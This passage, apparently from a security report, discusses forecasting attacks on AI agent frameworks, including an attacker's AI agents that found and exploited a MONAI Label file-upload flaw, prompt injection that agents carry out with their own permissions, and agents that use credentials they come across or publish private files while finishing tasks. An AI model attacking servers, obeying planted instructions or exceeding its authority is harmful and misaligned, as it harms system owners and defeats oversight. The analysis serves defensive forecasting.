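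Easy access alone is also a poor predictor of attacks. In Jacobs and colleagues' data, 88 percent of the flaws that attackers targeted in December 2022 required no account on the victim's system. But about 70 percent of all CVEs required no account, and attackers targeted only 5 percent of that group. A forecaster can set aside flaws that require an account, but attackers will still never target most of the rest.

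Automation matters because a single web request that works on one server will usually work on every other copy. The scanner that found PraisonAI made two passes of about 70 requests, each lasting around 50 seconds. The second pass tried addresses used by PraisonAI and by servers for the Model Context Protocol. A small framework such as PraisonAI, which had about 7,100 GitHub stars, can therefore attract attacks without anyone choosing it as a target. Abusing a chat group's list of permitted senders takes more preparation for each victim.

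A target's value to an attacker depends on what its owner has connected to it. Langflow's attackers took keys that could open other systems. An attacker could start a PraisonAI workflow but couldn't change its instructions, because the server ignored the text of the request. According to Clark, the easiest way to do harm was to start the workflow repeatedly and run up the owner's bill with the model provider. If the workflow could send messages or write files, the same flaw could do much more damage.

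CISA's list may also miss attacks on OpenClaw because few people can see them. It is easy to set up decoys that detect attacks on public servers, but an attack through a private chat on somebody's laptop may leave no trace outside that laptop. The count of zero in June is consistent with either no attacks or many unreported ones.

### Attackers' use of AI

Past conversion rates come largely from a period when people had to find each flaw and write the exploit themselves. *US tells agencies to patch a flaw hackers’ AI agents found* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign in which AI agents did both. Amazon's security team reported that an attacker, whom it linked to China with moderate confidence, gave the agents a list of university servers and told them to "obtain shell access". The campaign began on September 8, 2026, and lasted about 48 hours.

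Most of the agents' attempts failed. They spent about 16 hours on one university's database without getting in, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. The third target ran MONAI Label, a tool for labeling medical images. The agents mapped the program, found that its upload feature let them write files where they shouldn't, and used the flaw to take over the server. They wrote files to the server about 11 minutes after mapping the program.

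CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to its list on November 23, about eleven weeks after the campaign. No model based on published flaws could have predicted this attack, because the agents found the flaw during the attack itself. The eleven-minute figure comes from the only success in a campaign that mostly failed, so it doesn't show how long such attacks usually take. Amazon learned the details because the attacker had left the agents' control server open to the internet without a login. Similar campaigns with better-protected servers may go unnoticed.

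Google's threat researchers have also observed criminal groups and advanced hacking groups using systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions, according to Arghire (2026) in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

Cheaper exploits could lead attackers to target obscure products and flaws they used to ignore, which would raise the share of flaws exploited. Faster attacks could also raise the number of victims per flaw. Suppose half of the owners who are still vulnerable update each week. About 92 percent are vulnerable 20 hours after an advisory, but only 5 percent after 30 days, so an attack at 20 hours can reach about 18 times as many owners as one at 30 days. If owners update as slowly as the median company that Jacobs and colleagues cite, about 84 percent are still vulnerable after a month, and attackers gain little by hurrying.

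CISA's list doesn't yet show a clear rise. For CVEs published from mid-March to December 2025, CISA added an average of about 14 per month of publication to its list within 210 days. For the first quarter of 2026, the average was about 15. The number of CVEs published per day rose by 31 percent between the two periods, so the share that reached the list fell from 0.34 to 0.29 percent. Multiplying the higher number of CVEs by the earlier share would have overestimated the listings. These figures cover only CVEs published by March, and CISA's procedures limit what it lists, so they don't rule out a rise in attacks since then.

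### Incidents without a CVE

Many incidents don't require a flaw in the framework's code. For example, a framework may be working as designed when it runs a plugin built to secretly copy the owner's passwords. The number of victims depends on how many people install the plugin before someone removes it from the marketplace. One popular malicious plugin could cause more incidents than a hundred coding errors, but those incidents would not affect a curve fitted to advisories.

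Exposed installations are harder to classify. PraisonAI's missing login check received a CVE number because the developers had shipped the program that way, but the same opening gets no CVE number if an owner switches off the login on a well-designed framework. One example is the attacker's control server that Amazon described, which ran Cairn, an open-source agent framework for security testing. Its open connection revealed the full history of prompts and output.

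Prompt injection in the field is the hardest of these to count. A hidden instruction may leave no sign of unauthorized access, because the agent carries it out with its own permissions. Laboratory tests can't show how many real attempts occur. Lists of known exploited flaws can't either, because a successful injection often involves no specific flaw that could be listed. Decoy agents that read email and web pages could provide some of the missing data, much as honeypots do for attacks on servers.

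### Incident databases and their gaps

Incident databases collect cases by the harm done, so they can include malicious plugins and prompt injection. But the *Agent Incident Registry* of Kumar and colleagues has only 97 records of real harm involving an adversary, spread over many products and kinds of attack. That is far too few to estimate a separate rate for each framework.

The databases also include only harm that somebody notices and makes public. Clark warns that a successful intrusion through PraisonAI's missing login looks the same as normal use in the program's own logs. The owner might learn of it only from an unexpected bill, and a company that finds an intrusion may have no duty to announce it. Lists of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited also don't show how many victims there were.

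Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both miss. If one contains 60 incidents, another contains 40, and 12 appear in both, the standard estimate of the total is 60 × 40 / 12, or 200. The two databases together list 88 of them. The method assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. But both probably draw on the same news stories, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Inconsistent definitions can make it too high, because the same incident may look like two different ones.

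Agents can also cause breaches without an attacker, for instance by using credentials they come across to get around an obstacle, or by publishing private files while trying to finish a task. Failures without an attacker account for 47 percent of the registry's harmful records. They need a separate forecast because nobody is searching for a weakness or copying a successful exploit to other targets, so flaw counts and EPSS scores are of little use for predicting them. Developers could estimate part of the rate by running agents on realistic tasks and recording how often the agents exceed their authority.
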